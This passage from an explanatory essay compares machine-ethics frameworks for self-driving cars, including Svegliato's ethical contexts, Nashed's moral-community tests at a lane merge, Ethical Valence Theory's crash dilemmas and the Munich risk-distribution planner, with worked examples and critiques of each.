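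Ross also held that a slight gain does not justify neglecting a duty. He thought one should keep a promise that would produce 1,000 units of good for one person even if breaking it would produce 1,001 for someone else, and that only a much larger difference would justify breaking it. The car, by contrast, will neglect a duty to save a single second as long as it has tolerance left, and after that it will not neglect one even to save a life.

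Ross saw no general rules for weighing duties against each other, and he left the decision to judgment in the particular case. The car's designer, by contrast, must set every penalty in advance, although a penalty can vary from state to state. Ross also thought that a person who rightly breaks a promise should feel compunction and make up for it. This duty to make amends, like the duties of fidelity and gratitude, depends on what happened earlier. An MDP state contains no history unless the designer adds it, so by default the car cannot account for duties created by its earlier driving.

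Earlier machine-ethics programs drew on Ross's theory for problems in which duties do compete. *MedEthEx* gave advice on medical dilemmas, and *EthEl* reminded elderly patients to take their medication. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) describes how both used a version of the theory designed for medical ethics and relied on inductive logic programming. This technique infers general rules from examples, so a developer does not have to guess every weight.

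Hursthouse, a virtue ethicist, defines a right action as what a virtuous agent would do in the circumstances, and she allows that two virtuous agents may act differently in the same situation without either being wrong. The car's test in the exemplar context allows this too, because it requires only one matching trajectory.

It also produces combinations that no exemplar would endorse. Suppose one careful driver goes a little faster on Gray Street because she knows it well, and another does the same on Oak Road. The planner can take the fastest choice anyone made in each state, so the car goes faster on both.

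A bigger problem is that a record of actions leaves out most of what virtue ethicists mean by virtue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) describes a virtue as a settled disposition to notice, feel and choose in certain ways, for certain reasons. It warns against attributing a virtue to someone based on a series of similar actions, especially when the reasons are unknown. A driver who slows down near a school because she cares about the children may produce the same trajectory as one who slows down because she has seen a police car. The difference matters in situations that the examples do not cover, such as a school fair on a Saturday, where the caring driver still slows down but the car has no matching example to follow.

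The philosopher Linda Zagzebski's exemplarism is a closer fit. On her account, people identify good examples before they have any criteria for goodness, then work out their moral concepts from those examples. The car could do the first step. Hursthouse's view is further from the encoding, since she holds that a person can ask directly whether an act would be kind or unjust, without having to imagine what an exemplar would do. She also rejects the demand that a moral theory give instructions that "any reasonably clever adolescent could follow", because acting well takes experience and judgment. A planner needs even more explicit instructions, so collecting more example drives would not be enough to encode virtue ethics.

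Svegliato and colleagues acknowledge that their frameworks are simplified to be tractable and may not capture every nuance, and they invite others to build richer ones. That is a fair defense of the method, which works the same under any name, but a weaker defense of the names themselves. A buyer who hears that a car follows virtue ethics will expect good judgment in unfamiliar situations, which the exemplar test does not provide. "Banned states", "a penalty budget" and "approved examples" would describe the three contexts more accurately.

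### Who writes the context, and what it leaves out

An ethicist chooses the ethical context in Svegliato and colleagues' 2020 design, but a developer chooses it in the 2021 version. The researchers still want developers to seek continual feedback from the people a system affects, and they warn against choosing a framework because it is easy to implement. In their user study, the experts received the moral requirements ready-made, so the results don't show whether they would have chosen good ones themselves.

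An ethical context can refer only to what the task model contains. Forbidden states, penalties and example drives are all defined using the model's states, which record the road, its type, the pedestrian traffic and the speed. The researchers give wildlife as an example of something an ethicist might want to protect. To protect deer, the ethicist needs the engineer to add a feature for deer, which doubles the number of road states. So although a developer can replace the ethics without changing the task model, extending the ethics often requires extending the model first.

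The three contexts handle missing cases differently. Suppose the engineer adds deer to the model and nobody updates the ethical context. A list of forbidden states that names only the old states would let the car pass deer at any speed, and the duties would assign no penalty for doing so. Under the exemplars, no example shows what to do near a deer, so every action there fails the test and the system may become unrealizable. Exemplars are therefore the safest of the three when the context is incomplete, but they are also the most likely to leave the car with no permitted action.

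The contexts represent pedestrians only as light or heavy traffic, and other drivers only indirectly, through the duty of smooth operation. In *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein later added contexts that model the people a system affects.

### Justifying a tolerance

A tolerance of 3 can only be interpreted alongside the penalties, because doubling both the tolerance and the penalties leaves the car's driving unchanged. The tolerance therefore needs a unit that an outsider can judge, and at least two are possible. If each violation has a penalty of 1, the tolerance is the expected number of violations allowed per trip, as in the user study. If each penalty equals the added chance of injuring somebody, the tolerance is the risk allowed per trip, which a regulator could compare with the risk from human drivers.

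Even then, a limit per trip has odd effects. If a passenger stops halfway and enters a new destination, the car's allowance resets. Even a low limit also adds up across a fleet. One violation per trip would have allowed Waymo's driverless cars about 1.5 million violations in California in September 2026.

The savings in the table cannot justify a tolerance by themselves, because they only show what passengers gain. On Ross's view, justifying one would require a duty that competes with careful driving, such as getting someone to the emergency room. A trip to the office usually involves no such duty. This suggests setting the tolerance according to the purpose of the trip, with zero as the default.

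### Combining several principles

Svegliato and colleagues suggest requiring a policy to satisfy every stakeholder's principle, which gives each stakeholder a veto. Suppose that one group wants the full list of forbidden states and another would accept duties with a tolerance of 9. The fastest policy that obeys the list neglects no duty, so it satisfies both groups, and task 1 takes 21.13 percent longer than under the amoral policy, the same increase as with the list alone. In general, a combination of principles adds at least as much time as any one of them would alone.

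A veto works well when each group wants to prevent a different harm, but badly when preventing one harm causes another. If parents forbid anything above low speed on the street past the school, and residents forbid low speed there in light traffic because of the queues, no speed is allowed in light traffic. The car then has to take another route, and if there is none, it cannot make the trip.

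## Whose interests the car counts when lanes merge

The car can satisfy all three ethical contexts for the simulated city without estimating how its driving affects anyone else, because none of them represents another person's interests. This omission matters most when road users compete for the same space. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) gives the example of two automated cars approaching a narrowing road, each claiming the right of way.

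In 2021, Nashed and colleagues studied a similar case, in which two lanes merge into one at a construction site. A car with the right of way can let another car in or drive on. The planner works as it did in the simulated city, but the ethical context now contains models of the other drivers.

### The moral community

A moral community is the set of beings whose welfare counts when someone decides what to do. Philosophers disagree about who belongs. Many utilitarians include all humans and many animals because they are conscious, while other theories include only the parties to a social contract or beings that can reason. Nashed and colleagues define a machine's moral community as a set of agents {1, …, N} that deserve moral consideration in its operation. The ethical context models an agent i as a pair (Sᵢ, Vᵢ), where Sᵢ lists the situations the agent can be in and Vᵢ gives each situation's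 value to the agent.

A system is "inclusive" if it models every member of the moral community, "selective" if it models some and "exclusive" if it models none. The car in the simulated city was exclusive under all three contexts. An exclusive system still has an implied moral community. For example, a duty to stay in lane protects passengers and other motorists, but it may not protect cyclists or a van unloading at the curb.

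Nashed and colleagues argue that developers are less likely to forget a group if they have to list and model everyone. But the developer still decides who goes on the list. At a merge, it could include cyclists, pedestrians, construction workers, emergency vehicles and even businesses that depend on the road. For simplicity, the researchers included only the other vehicles nearby.

### How the planner estimates its effect on others

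Each vehicle has the same Markov decision process. Its state records whether the vehicle is moving, which lane it is in, its place in line and how many cars have yet to merge from each lane. A vehicle loses one point for every time step until it reaches the single lane, so a value of −3 means roughly three more steps of waiting. The transition probabilities favor one lane, so drivers in the other wait longer on average.

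To estimate how an action affects another driver, the planner uses two functions:

- The correspondence function pᵢ(s, sᵢ) gives the probability that driver i is in situation sᵢ when the car is in state s. If the car is at the front of the left lane, for example, the probability that anyone else is there is zero.
- The impact function fᵢ(s, s′, sᵢ, sᵢ′) gives the probability that the car's move from s to s′ will cause driver i to move from sᵢ to sᵢ′. If the car merges, for example, everyone behind it moves up one place.

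The planner then calculates how well off driver i is now, and how well off the driver will be after the car takes action a:

Nowᵢ(s) = Σ pᵢ(s, sᵢ) Vᵢ(sᵢ)

Nextᵢ(s, a) = Σ pᵢ(s, sᵢ) T(s, a, s′) fᵢ(s, s′, sᵢ, sᵢ′) Vᵢ(sᵢ′)

The sums run over every situation the driver might be in now and, for Nextᵢ, every state that might follow for the car and the driver.

### Three tests

Each test has a tolerance τ in the same units as the values, so a tolerance of 1 equals about one step of waiting.

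**Act utilitarianism** holds that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being in total. A policy π passes if, in every state s,

Σᵢ Nextᵢ(s, π(s)) ≥ maxₐ Σᵢ Nextᵢ(s, a) − τ

In other words, the chosen action must come within τ of the best total that any action could achieve.

**The Golden Rule** tells people to treat others as they would want to be treated. A policy passes if, in every state s and for every driver i,

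Nowᵢ(s) − Nextᵢ(s, π(s)) ≤ τ

This means that no action may leave any single driver worse off by more than τ.

**The veil of ignorance** is John Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose the principles of their society without knowing their own place in it. For the car, the designer chooses which features of the state to hide, such as the lane. A policy passes if

|V^π(s) − Vᵢ(sᵢ)| ≤ τ whenever s and sᵢ agree on every feature that is not hidden

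With the lane hidden, the car may not be much better or worse off than a driver whose position differs only in the lane.

A small example shows how the tests differ. Suppose the car is at the front of the open lane with Cal behind it, and Ana is at the front of the closing lane with Ben behind her. The table gives each driver's expected wait in time steps.

| Driver | Now | If the car lets Ana in | If the car drives on |
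|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Ben | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Cal | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 8 | 11 |

Under the utilitarian test, the car must let Ana in unless the tolerance is at least 3. Under the Golden Rule, letting her in delays Cal by one step, while driving on delays Ana and Ben by one step each. If the tolerance is below 1, both actions fail and the system is unrealizable, meaning no policy passes. If it is 1 or above, both actions pass and the car drives on, because that is faster for its own passenger. For the veil of ignorance, suppose the car expects to wait 2 steps and a driver in the same position in the closing lane expects to wait 4. The policy then passes only if the tolerance is at least 2.

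These formulas only loosely match the ideas behind them. Nashed and colleagues describe the utilitarian rule as minimizing the driving time of all agents, but the community in their experiment includes only the other vehicles. The passenger's time therefore counts only in the reward, which the planner uses to choose among policies that already satisfy the rule. Bentham and Mill would have counted the passenger equally. If letting Ana in delayed the passenger by four steps, driving on would be the better choice under a full utilitarian sum.

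The Golden Rule can also be formalized in several ways. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) describes one version based on the acting agent's own preferences and another in which people apply the rule as they would want others to apply it. Nashed and colleagues' version uses the other drivers' values and only limits harm. Ana would like the car to let her in, but the test allows the car to leave her waiting as long as her prospects do not get much worse.

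In the veil test, the other drivers' values come from the amoral policy and stay fixed while the planner searches for a policy. The car can therefore reduce an inequality only by changing its own wait, even if its waiting helps nobody.

### When the car lets others in

Nashed and colleagues compared the tests on a merge with two places in each lane. Without a moral test, the car never let anyone in. The table shows the tolerances that produced each kind of behavior. In one version of the Golden Rule experiment, the car had an extra chance of causing an accident in some states.

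| Test | No policy passes | Always lets others in | Sometimes does | Never does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | – | below 1.80 | 1.80 to 3.80 | 3.80 or more |
| Golden Rule | – | – | below 0.48 | 0.48 or more |
| Golden Rule, with accidents | below 0.50 | – | – | 0.50 or more |
| Veil over lane | below 1.69 | – | – | 1.69 or more |
| Veil over whether the vehicle is moving | below 1.50 | – | – | 1.50 or more |
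| Veil over both | below 1.78 | – | – | 1.78 or more |

The veil results cover only policies that assign a single action to each state. Policies that choose at random could produce mixed behavior.

In the last four rows, the test either leaves the car without a policy or has no effect on whether it lets others in. Only the utilitarian test and the Golden Rule without accidents make the car more accommodating. Letting others in is not always more ethical, because it delays the drivers behind the car.

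*A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles* (Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues, 2025) criticizes frameworks that rely on one ethical theory, partly because such frameworks lead to conflicting outcomes. In this merge, for example, at a tolerance of 1, the utilitarian car always lets others in, the Golden Rule car never does, and the veil car has no policy. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the utilitarian tolerance applies to all drivers together and the Golden Rule tolerance applies to each driver separately, but a designer would still have to choose among the theories.

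*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) instead puts several moral theories into one variant of the Markov decision process. It builds on a method that judges each action in hindsight, from each of its possible outcomes. An argument for an action loses force if the action missed an ethically better outcome. The method then selects the action that is least objectionable across these arguments.

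### Why having no solution can be useful

The utilitarian test always has a solution because some action has the highest total, even when every action is bad. Nashed and colleagues warn that the resulting policy may be unsuitable for real use because nothing limits how much task performance it gives up. In their simulation, a car that always lets others in soon gets its turn because the line is short. On a road where cars kept arriving in the closing lane, it could wait indefinitely.

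A total can also hide a large loss to one person. If the alternative is to change nothing, an action passes the utilitarian test when it delays one driver by 10 steps and saves eleven others one step each. The Golden Rule would block it at any tolerance below 10.

In the version with accidents, at least one state put another driver at too much risk whatever the car did, so the planner returned no policy. Nashed and colleagues count this as a benefit because it makes developers reconsider their technical approach and whether an autonomous system is the right solution. This helps only at the design stage, since a car already in traffic has to do something.

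The safeguard also depends on the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.50, the car passes the test without ever letting anyone in, although the risk of an accident is the same. The test measures only changes in value, so a tolerance set to allow a short delay also allows any danger that lowers the expected value by the same amount. Svegliato and colleagues had objected to penalties in the reward for much the same reason.

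### Tolerance and the price of morality

The price of morality is the largest loss in task value in any state. Nashed and colleagues found that it often stays the same when a higher tolerance changes the policy. Suppose that letting others in delays the passenger by 5 steps in one state and 3 in another. If a higher tolerance lets the car drive on in the second state but not the first, the passenger gains but the price is still 5. The utilitarian car's policy changed several times in this way without changing the price.

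The researchers considered the average or median loss, but chose the maximum because an average can hide a badly affected state. A developer who watches only the maximum loss could miss a change in how the car treats other drivers. Adjusting the tolerance also cannot produce every policy. For example, no setting made the Golden Rule car let others in every time.

### When the models of other drivers are uninformative

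To find out how much the tests depend on their predictions, Nashed and colleagues replaced the correspondence functions, the impact functions or both with uniform ones, which treat all possibilities as equally likely.

With uniform correspondence functions, the planner had no information about where the other drivers were. The Golden Rule car then had no policy at any tolerance below 60. The utilitarian car sometimes let others in at tolerances up to 23.43, compared with 3.80 before.

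With uniform impact functions, the car never let anyone in under either test, even at a tolerance of zero, because the planner could not distinguish the effects of its two actions on other people. This is the more dangerous failure because the system drives exactly like the amoral car and still passes its moral test, so nothing alerts the developer. A manufacturer's claim that its car passes such a test therefore means little without evidence that the impact functions are accurate.

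### What it costs to compute

For the Golden Rule, the number of operations needed to write the constraints is at most about

3 × |A| × |M| × |S|² × |Sᵢ|²

where |A| is the number of actions, |M| the number of drivers in the model, |S| the number of states for the car and |Sᵢ| the number for each other driver. Doubling the number of states for everyone makes this 16 times larger. The utilitarian limit is higher again by a factor of |A|. The veil of ignorance is much cheaper because it does not predict the effects of actions.

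With four drivers, two actions and about 100 states each, the formula gives 2.4 billion operations, but the planner produced a policy in under a second because most transitions are impossible and it can skip them. The largest test had 14 vehicles with more than 1,700 states each, for which the formula gives about 700 trillion operations, but it still covered only a single merge with no pedestrians or cyclists.

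Developers also have to build a model of each member of the community. Nashed and colleagues think this requires meetings with the people affected, perhaps with help from social scientists, because large online surveys are too general for a particular use. The Golden Rule makes the job a little easier, since it checks each driver separately and developers can add or remove one model without affecting the others.

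### Claims of different strength

The cars in the merging study all have the same model, and a step of waiting counts equally for every driver. *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method that can give people different weights. In its Ethical Valence Theory, every road user has a claim not to be harmed by the car, and the claim is stronger if the injury would be worse. Each road user also has a valence, a rank based on how acceptable the public would find it to favor that person. A rule called a moral profile combines claims and valences into a decision.

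The 2020 version applies only in a dilemma. The car has three duties: not to endanger its passengers, not to endanger other road users and to obey traffic rules. If every available action would violate at least one of them, the car switches from its ordinary planner to this procedure:

1. Calculate the harm to each road user in each possible collision, as the change in that person's velocity multiplied by a vulnerability factor. The factor is 1/(1 − p), where p is the probability of serious injury.
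2. Average the harm over the possible results of each action. In the example below, an action usually succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leads to one of the neighboring outcomes.
3. Classify a collision as severe if the difference in speed exceeds a limit, which is 6.94 meters per second for a pedestrian and 7.78 for a frontal crash between vehicles.
4. Choose an action using the valences and the moral profile.

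Evans and colleagues give a sample ranking, from highest to lowest: young pedestrians, old pedestrians, young passengers, old passengers, adult pedestrians and adult passengers. They based it on research suggesting that people in Western societies prefer to spare the young and the vulnerable. They also describe two profiles. "Risk-averse altruism" protects the person with the highest valence unless the danger to the car's passengers is severe. "Threshold egoism" protects the passengers unless the danger to someone with a higher valence is severe.

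### A child, an oncoming car and a wall

In Evans and colleagues' example, a BMW X5 carries a child and two adults. It can swerve left into an oncoming Citroën with a child and an old person inside, go straight and hit a child on foot, or swerve right into a wall. The child on foot has the highest valence, followed by the people in the Citroën and then those in the BMW. The table shows the expected harm at two speeds.

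| BMW's speed | Action | Harm in the BMW | Harm in the Citroën | Harm to the child on foot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s (34 mph) | Hit the Citroën | 7.02 | 15.12 | 1.57 |
| 15 m/s | Hit the child | 2.46 | 1.68 | 12.57 |
| 15 m/s | Hit the wall | 12.64 | 0 | 1.57 |
| 7.5 m/s (17 mph) | Hit the Citroën | 4.08 | 9.76 | 0.56 |
| 7.5 m/s | Hit the child | 1.12 | 1.08 | 4.51 |
| 7.5 m/s | Hit the wall | 4.86 | 0 | 0.56 |

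The names of the profiles are a poor guide to what the car will do. At 34 mph, all three collisions exceed the limits, so the altruist profile switches to protecting the passengers and the car runs over the child. The egoist profile is not allowed to put the child or the people in the Citroën in severe danger, so the car hits the wall. At 17 mph, where only the crash with the Citroën is severe, the altruist car hits the wall and the egoist car hits the child.

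The altruist car's choice at 34 mph also depends on a questionable measure of danger. The model assumes that hitting a pedestrian does not slow the BMW, so the collision does not harm the passengers. The 2.46 in the table comes entirely from the chance that the car will miss the child and hit the Citroën or the wall. Evans and colleagues still classify this option as severe for the passengers because the difference in speed between the car and the child exceeds the limit.

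A method without valences gives a more consistent answer here. One rule that de Moura, Chatila and colleagues (2020) tested in *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles* minimizes the total expected harm. Applied to the table, it selects the wall at both speeds, with totals of 14.21 and 5.42. But it counts each vehicle as one road user, no matter how many people are inside.

All these figures are rough. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that a car cannot obtain details such as how its occupants are sitting, and their example assumes that it has perfect information about everyone's position. The procedure also predicts only one step ahead, so it may not account for a second crash caused by avoiding the first.

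### The objection to ranking people

Many people would object to a car that values one life over another because of age. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that their theory discriminates between road users and that ethics codes condemn this. Ranking road users can also have bad side effects. In an example they take from Noah Goodall, a car must hit one of two motorcyclists. Hitting the one with a helmet because he is likely to suffer less would discourage riders from wearing helmets, while hitting the other would seem to punish him for not wearing one.

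They answered in 2020 that the ranking is adjustable. A designer could rank road users only by type or vulnerability, placing pedestrians above people in vehicles regardless of age. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023) adds that a valence should not measure someone's popularity. It is meant to let considerations such as vulnerability, fairness and liability affect the decision when weighing physical harm alone would lead to an unacceptable one.

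This is a reasonable defense of ranking by vulnerability, but it does not fit the paper's sample ranking, which uses age and draws on research about whom people prefer to spare. The ranking can also determine who gets hit. Suppose the pedestrian in the example is 40. The sample ranking places an adult pedestrian below the BMW, which has a child inside. At 34 mph, threshold egoism as defined no longer protects the pedestrian, so the car would hit the adult, whereas it would have hit the wall to spare a child. If pedestrians ranked above passengers regardless of age, the car would hit the wall in both cases.

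A smaller problem with ranking by vulnerability is that the harm formula already includes a vulnerability factor. A designer who also uses vulnerability to set the valence counts it twice and needs a reason to do so.

The 2023 version extends valences to ordinary driving. The planner's reward already includes a penalty for getting too close to other road users, and each person's valence multiplies that penalty. The car therefore slows down more or leaves more room for someone whose claim outranks its passengers'. This makes the theory relevant to every trip, but it also puts people's safety into the same sum as progress along the route. Evans and colleagues deny that the car itself does any moral reasoning, since it only processes numbers whose meaning it does not understand. They hold the people who design, build and deploy it responsible for its choices.

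## Planners that share out the risk of a crash

Self-driving cars rarely have to choose whom to hit, but a car's position in the lane always affects who is at risk. When a car drives between a truck and a cyclist, moving toward the truck makes the cyclist safer and the car's passengers less safe, and moving toward the cyclist does the opposite. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022; journal version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, February 2023) describes a planner that makes this choice by explicit principles and ignores age and other personal characteristics. The researchers, from the Technical University of Munich, were concerned that passengers have an incentive to ride in cars that protect them whatever the risk to others. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to shift risk onto people outside the car.

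### How the Munich planner chooses a trajectory

The planner repeats four steps ten times a second:

1. It generates a batch of candidate trajectories for the next two seconds and estimates the risk that each one creates for every road user it has detected.
2. It sorts the candidates into four levels of validity. The checks include whether the car can physically drive the trajectory, whether it would hit something and whether the risk exceeds a set maximum.
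3. It calculates a cost for each candidate in the highest level that contains any.
4. It starts to drive the candidate with the lowest cost, then plans again.

In ordinary driving, the cost of a trajectory u has three parts:

J_total(u) = J_risk(u) + J_mobility(u) + J_comfort(u)

The mobility cost rises when the car falls behind its target speed, and the comfort cost rises with harsh movements. If no candidate reaches the highest level, the planner minimizes the risk cost alone.

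### Estimating the risk

The risk to a road user is R = p × H, where p is the probability of a collision and H is the harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. To estimate p, a neural network predicts where each road user will be at each moment, as a bell curve around the most likely path. The planner then calculates the probability that the car and the road user will overlap.

For H, the planner first works out how much the crash would change each party's velocity. For party A in a crash with party B,

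Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions of travel. Suppose a 1,900 kg car at 30 mph hits a cyclist who, with the bicycle, weighs 100 kg and is riding the same way at 10 mph. The square root is then the difference in speed, 20 mph. The cyclist's velocity changes by 1,900/2,000 of that, or 19 mph, and the car's by 1 mph.

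The harm follows from an S-shaped curve:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

H is the probability of an injury of level 3 or higher on the Maximum Abbreviated Injury Scale, which starts at minor injuries. The team fitted the constants to American crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and people not enclosed by one. The constant c_area depends on which part of a vehicle is hit. Crashes on the driver's side look worse in the records because the passenger seat is often empty, so the team treated both sides alike.

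For each road user, the planner uses the highest value of p × H over the two seconds. Adding the values would count the same crash more than once, because a collision with a cyclist 1.0 seconds from now and one with the same cyclist 1.1 seconds from now are two versions of one crash. Crashes with different road users are separate events, and the planner combines the car's own risks from them as 1 − Π(1 − R). For example, a 1 percent risk from a van and a 2 percent risk from a truck combine to 2.98 percent.

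These estimates cover uncertainty about where other people will go, but not errors in detecting them. In his dissertation on the planner, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger (2024) also points out that the bell curves extend beyond the edge of the road. They therefore assign some probability to places where a vehicle could not be, so the planner underestimates the chance of a collision on the road.

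### The maximum acceptable risk

Geisslinger and colleagues compare their maximum acceptable risk, R_max, to a speed limit, which also accepts some danger in exchange for mobility. They leave the value of R_max to public debate.

In an example from Geisslinger's dissertation, a car is behind a slow scooter on a rural road with heavy oncoming traffic. Without a limit on risk, the car overtakes, because the planner penalizes driving below the target speed more than it penalizes the risk. With the limit, R_max, set to 10⁻⁷ (one in ten million), every overtaking trajectory is too risky, so the car stays behind the scooter without needing a specific rule about overtaking. The limit works only if the planning horizon is long enough. With a horizon of one second instead of two, the planner could not properly assess the danger of overtaking, and the car might start a maneuver the planner would otherwise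 have rejected.

R_max, the Munich planner's limit on risk, resembles the moral constraint in Svegliato and colleagues' route planner, but it is weaker. The Munich planner chooses a trajectory below the limit when it has one. Otherwise, it returns the best trajectory at the next level of validity. This suits a car already in traffic, but it means R_max does not guarantee that the risk people actually face stays below the limit.

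### Four principles for dividing the risk

Among valid trajectories, the planner distributes the risk according to four principles, each with its own formula. In these formulas, n is the number of risks on the planner's list.

- **Lowest total risk** (the "Bayes principle"): J_B = (1/n) Σ Rᵢ, the average risk.
- **Equality**: J_E = the average of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all pairs.
- **Protection of the worst-off** ("maximin"): J_M = (max Hᵢ)ᵏ, the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely. The exponent k is at least 1 and shrinks the result, because harms are much larger numbers than risks.
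- **Responsibility**: J_R = Σ rᵢRᵢ, where rᵢ runs from 0 to just under 1 and measures how far person i is responsible for the danger.

The risk cost is a weighted sum of the four:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − (w_B/n) J_R

The list of risks has two entries for each possible collision, one for each side. The car can detect several vehicles that might hit it, but for each of them it considers only a collision with itself. If the planner compared total risks per person, the car's own passengers would always look worse off than they are.

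Evans and colleagues instead measure equality by the variance of the expected harm, so one large gap between people counts for more than several small ones. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses the Munich formulas for total risk, equality and the worst-off to train a driving agent.

The weights determine what the car does when the principles conflict. Geisslinger and colleagues gave every principle the same weight in their simulations and left the final values open. For his dissertation, Geisslinger derived weights from an online survey in which people each made nine choices between two ways of dividing risk between two strangers. The average weights across 247 participants were about 0.53 for total risk, 0.35 for the worst-off and 0.12 for equality. A weighted sum of these principles could reproduce all nine answers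 for 81 percent of participants, compared with about 7 percent of people answering at random. But individual weights varied widely, and Geisslinger calls the average a compromise rather than a consensus. Most participants were also young men, many of them German.

### When total risk and equality disagree

The numbers in this example are invented. A car is about to pass a cyclist while a truck approaches in the other lane. The car can pass close to the cyclist or leave more room by moving toward the truck. For simplicity, the example counts only the cyclist's risk from the car and the passenger's risk from the truck.

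| Trajectory | Cyclist's risk | Passenger's risk | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close | 1.2% × 0.5 = 0.006 | 0.125% × 0.8 = 0.001 | 0.0035 | 0.005 |
| Pass wide | 0.8% × 0.5 = 0.004 | 0.5% × 0.8 = 0.004 | 0.0040 | 0 |

Passing close has the lower total risk, but passing wide divides the risk equally. The worst-off principle gives both the same value, because the greatest possible harm is 0.8 either way. Without that shared term, the survey's weights give passing close a score of 0.53 × 0.0035 + 0.12 × 0.005 = 0.00246 and passing wide a score of 0.53 × 0.0040 = 0.00212. The car chooses the lower score and passes wide. It would pass close if equality had less than a tenth of the weight of total risk.

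The equality term can also reward a trajectory that raises one person's risk and lowers nobody's. Suppose another trajectory kept the cyclist's risk at 0.006 but raised the passenger's to 0.006, with the same greatest harm. If all the weights are 1, its cost is 0.0060, compared with 0.0085 for passing close, so the planner would prefer it. Philosophers call this the leveling-down objection to equality.

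In general, if the lowest risk on the list rises by a small amount δ and nothing else changes, the total-risk term rises by w_B δ/n and the equality term falls by 2w_E δ/n. The cost therefore falls whenever w_E is more than half of w_B. The equal weights in the 2022 simulations meet that condition, but the survey's weights do not, because equality has less than a quarter of the weight of total risk.

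### Discounting the risk of people who break the rules

The responsibility term makes the planner give less weight to the risk to people who cause danger. The planner identifies them by calculating each road user's "reachable set", the area the person can physically and legally reach by a given moment. If a possible collision lies outside a cyclist's set, for example because she would have to run a red light to be there, she counts as responsible for it. Motorists also always get a small rᵢ because their vehicles bring more danger into traffic. A driver who might run into the vehicle ahead counts as responsible for that collision.

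In the passing example, suppose the cyclist has broken a rule and the planner uses the survey's weights. The car still passes wide if her rᵢ is 0.5, but it passes close if her rᵢ is above about 0.63. Geisslinger and colleagues hope that such discounts will discourage people from stepping in front of self-driving cars and relying on them to stop. They do not say how large rᵢ should be for each violation.

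A subtraction in a cost function is dangerous, since a large enough one would make the planner try to increase someone's risk. The formula prevents this by tying the discount to w_B/n, the weight of that person's risk in the total-risk term. The division by n appears in Geisslinger's dissertation but not in the 2022 preprint. The preprint also misprints J_R as J_B in the last term of its risk cost, but correcting only that would not be enough. With five risks on the list and an rᵢ of 0.5, each unit of a person's risk would add 0.2 w_B to the cost and subtract 0.5 w_B, so endangering that person would lower the cost.

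Even that version protects people from the responsibility term alone, but not from the responsibility and equality terms combined. With the survey's weights, leveling down again improves the planner's score when the person with the lowest risk has an rᵢ above about 0.55.

The planner can also assign responsibility to the wrong person. Geisslinger and colleagues mention that a pedestrian who runs into the street to escape an attacker looks just like a careless one. A driver who swerves to avoid a vehicle hidden from the car's sensors may also appear to be at fault.

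### The test in 2,000 scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues compared three planners in 2,000 simulated scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of driving problems. Some scenarios come from recordings of real traffic, while others are hand-made and deliberately dangerous. The ethical planner used the principles above except responsibility, the selfish planner minimized only the risk to its own car, and the standard planner did not consider risk. They left responsibility for later because the simulated traffic does not react to the tested car, so avoiding a crash is always up to that car.

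Most estimated risks were close to zero, so the team looked at the 100 highest for each group of road users. The ethical and selfish planners, which both considered risk, did better than the standard planner for every group. The ethical planner put its own car at similar risk to the selfish planner, but put vulnerable road users at clearly lower risk. In the simulated crashes, however, vulnerable road users suffered similar harm under both. The team attributes this discrepancy to inaccurate risk estimates and the small number of crashes.

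Geisslinger later ran the 2,000 scenarios with the survey's weights and got a different result. He also tested each principle alone. The table shows the total harm, which is the sum of H for everyone hurt in all the simulated crashes.

| Planner | People in the car | Everyone else | Vulnerable road users only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
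| Ethical | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Total risk alone | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality alone | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off alone | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

This time, the ethical planner cut harm to vulnerable road users by more than half compared with the selfish one. The weights had changed, but the two sets of results are not enough to tell whether that explains the difference between them. There were so few crashes that a handful could account for much of it.

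Vulnerable road users suffered 1.91 less harm than under the selfish planner, while people in the self-driving car suffered 0.51 more and people in other vehicles suffered 1.07 more. Geisslinger describes this as a shift of harm from vulnerable road users to the car, but people in other vehicles bore about twice as much of the added harm as the car's own passengers.

The table also gives little support for combining the principles. Minimizing total risk alone produced slightly less harm overall than the ethical planner and almost the same harm to vulnerable road users. Used alone, the worst-off principle, which has about a third of the weight in the mixture, did nearly as badly as ignoring risk. It accounts for how severe a crash could be but not how likely it is, so it gives the car no reason to prefer an improbable severe crash to a probable one that is slightly less severe.

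Setting a maximum acceptable risk (R_max) changed total harm more than choosing between selfish and ethical driving did. When Geisslinger added an R_max of 10⁻⁵ to the ethical planner, total harm fell from 15.21 to 12.00, a drop about ten times the difference between the selfish and ethical planners. With a stricter limit of 10⁻⁶, total harm rose to 12.73. He suggests that slowing down or stopping can cause crashes in the simulation because other vehicles do not brake for the car.

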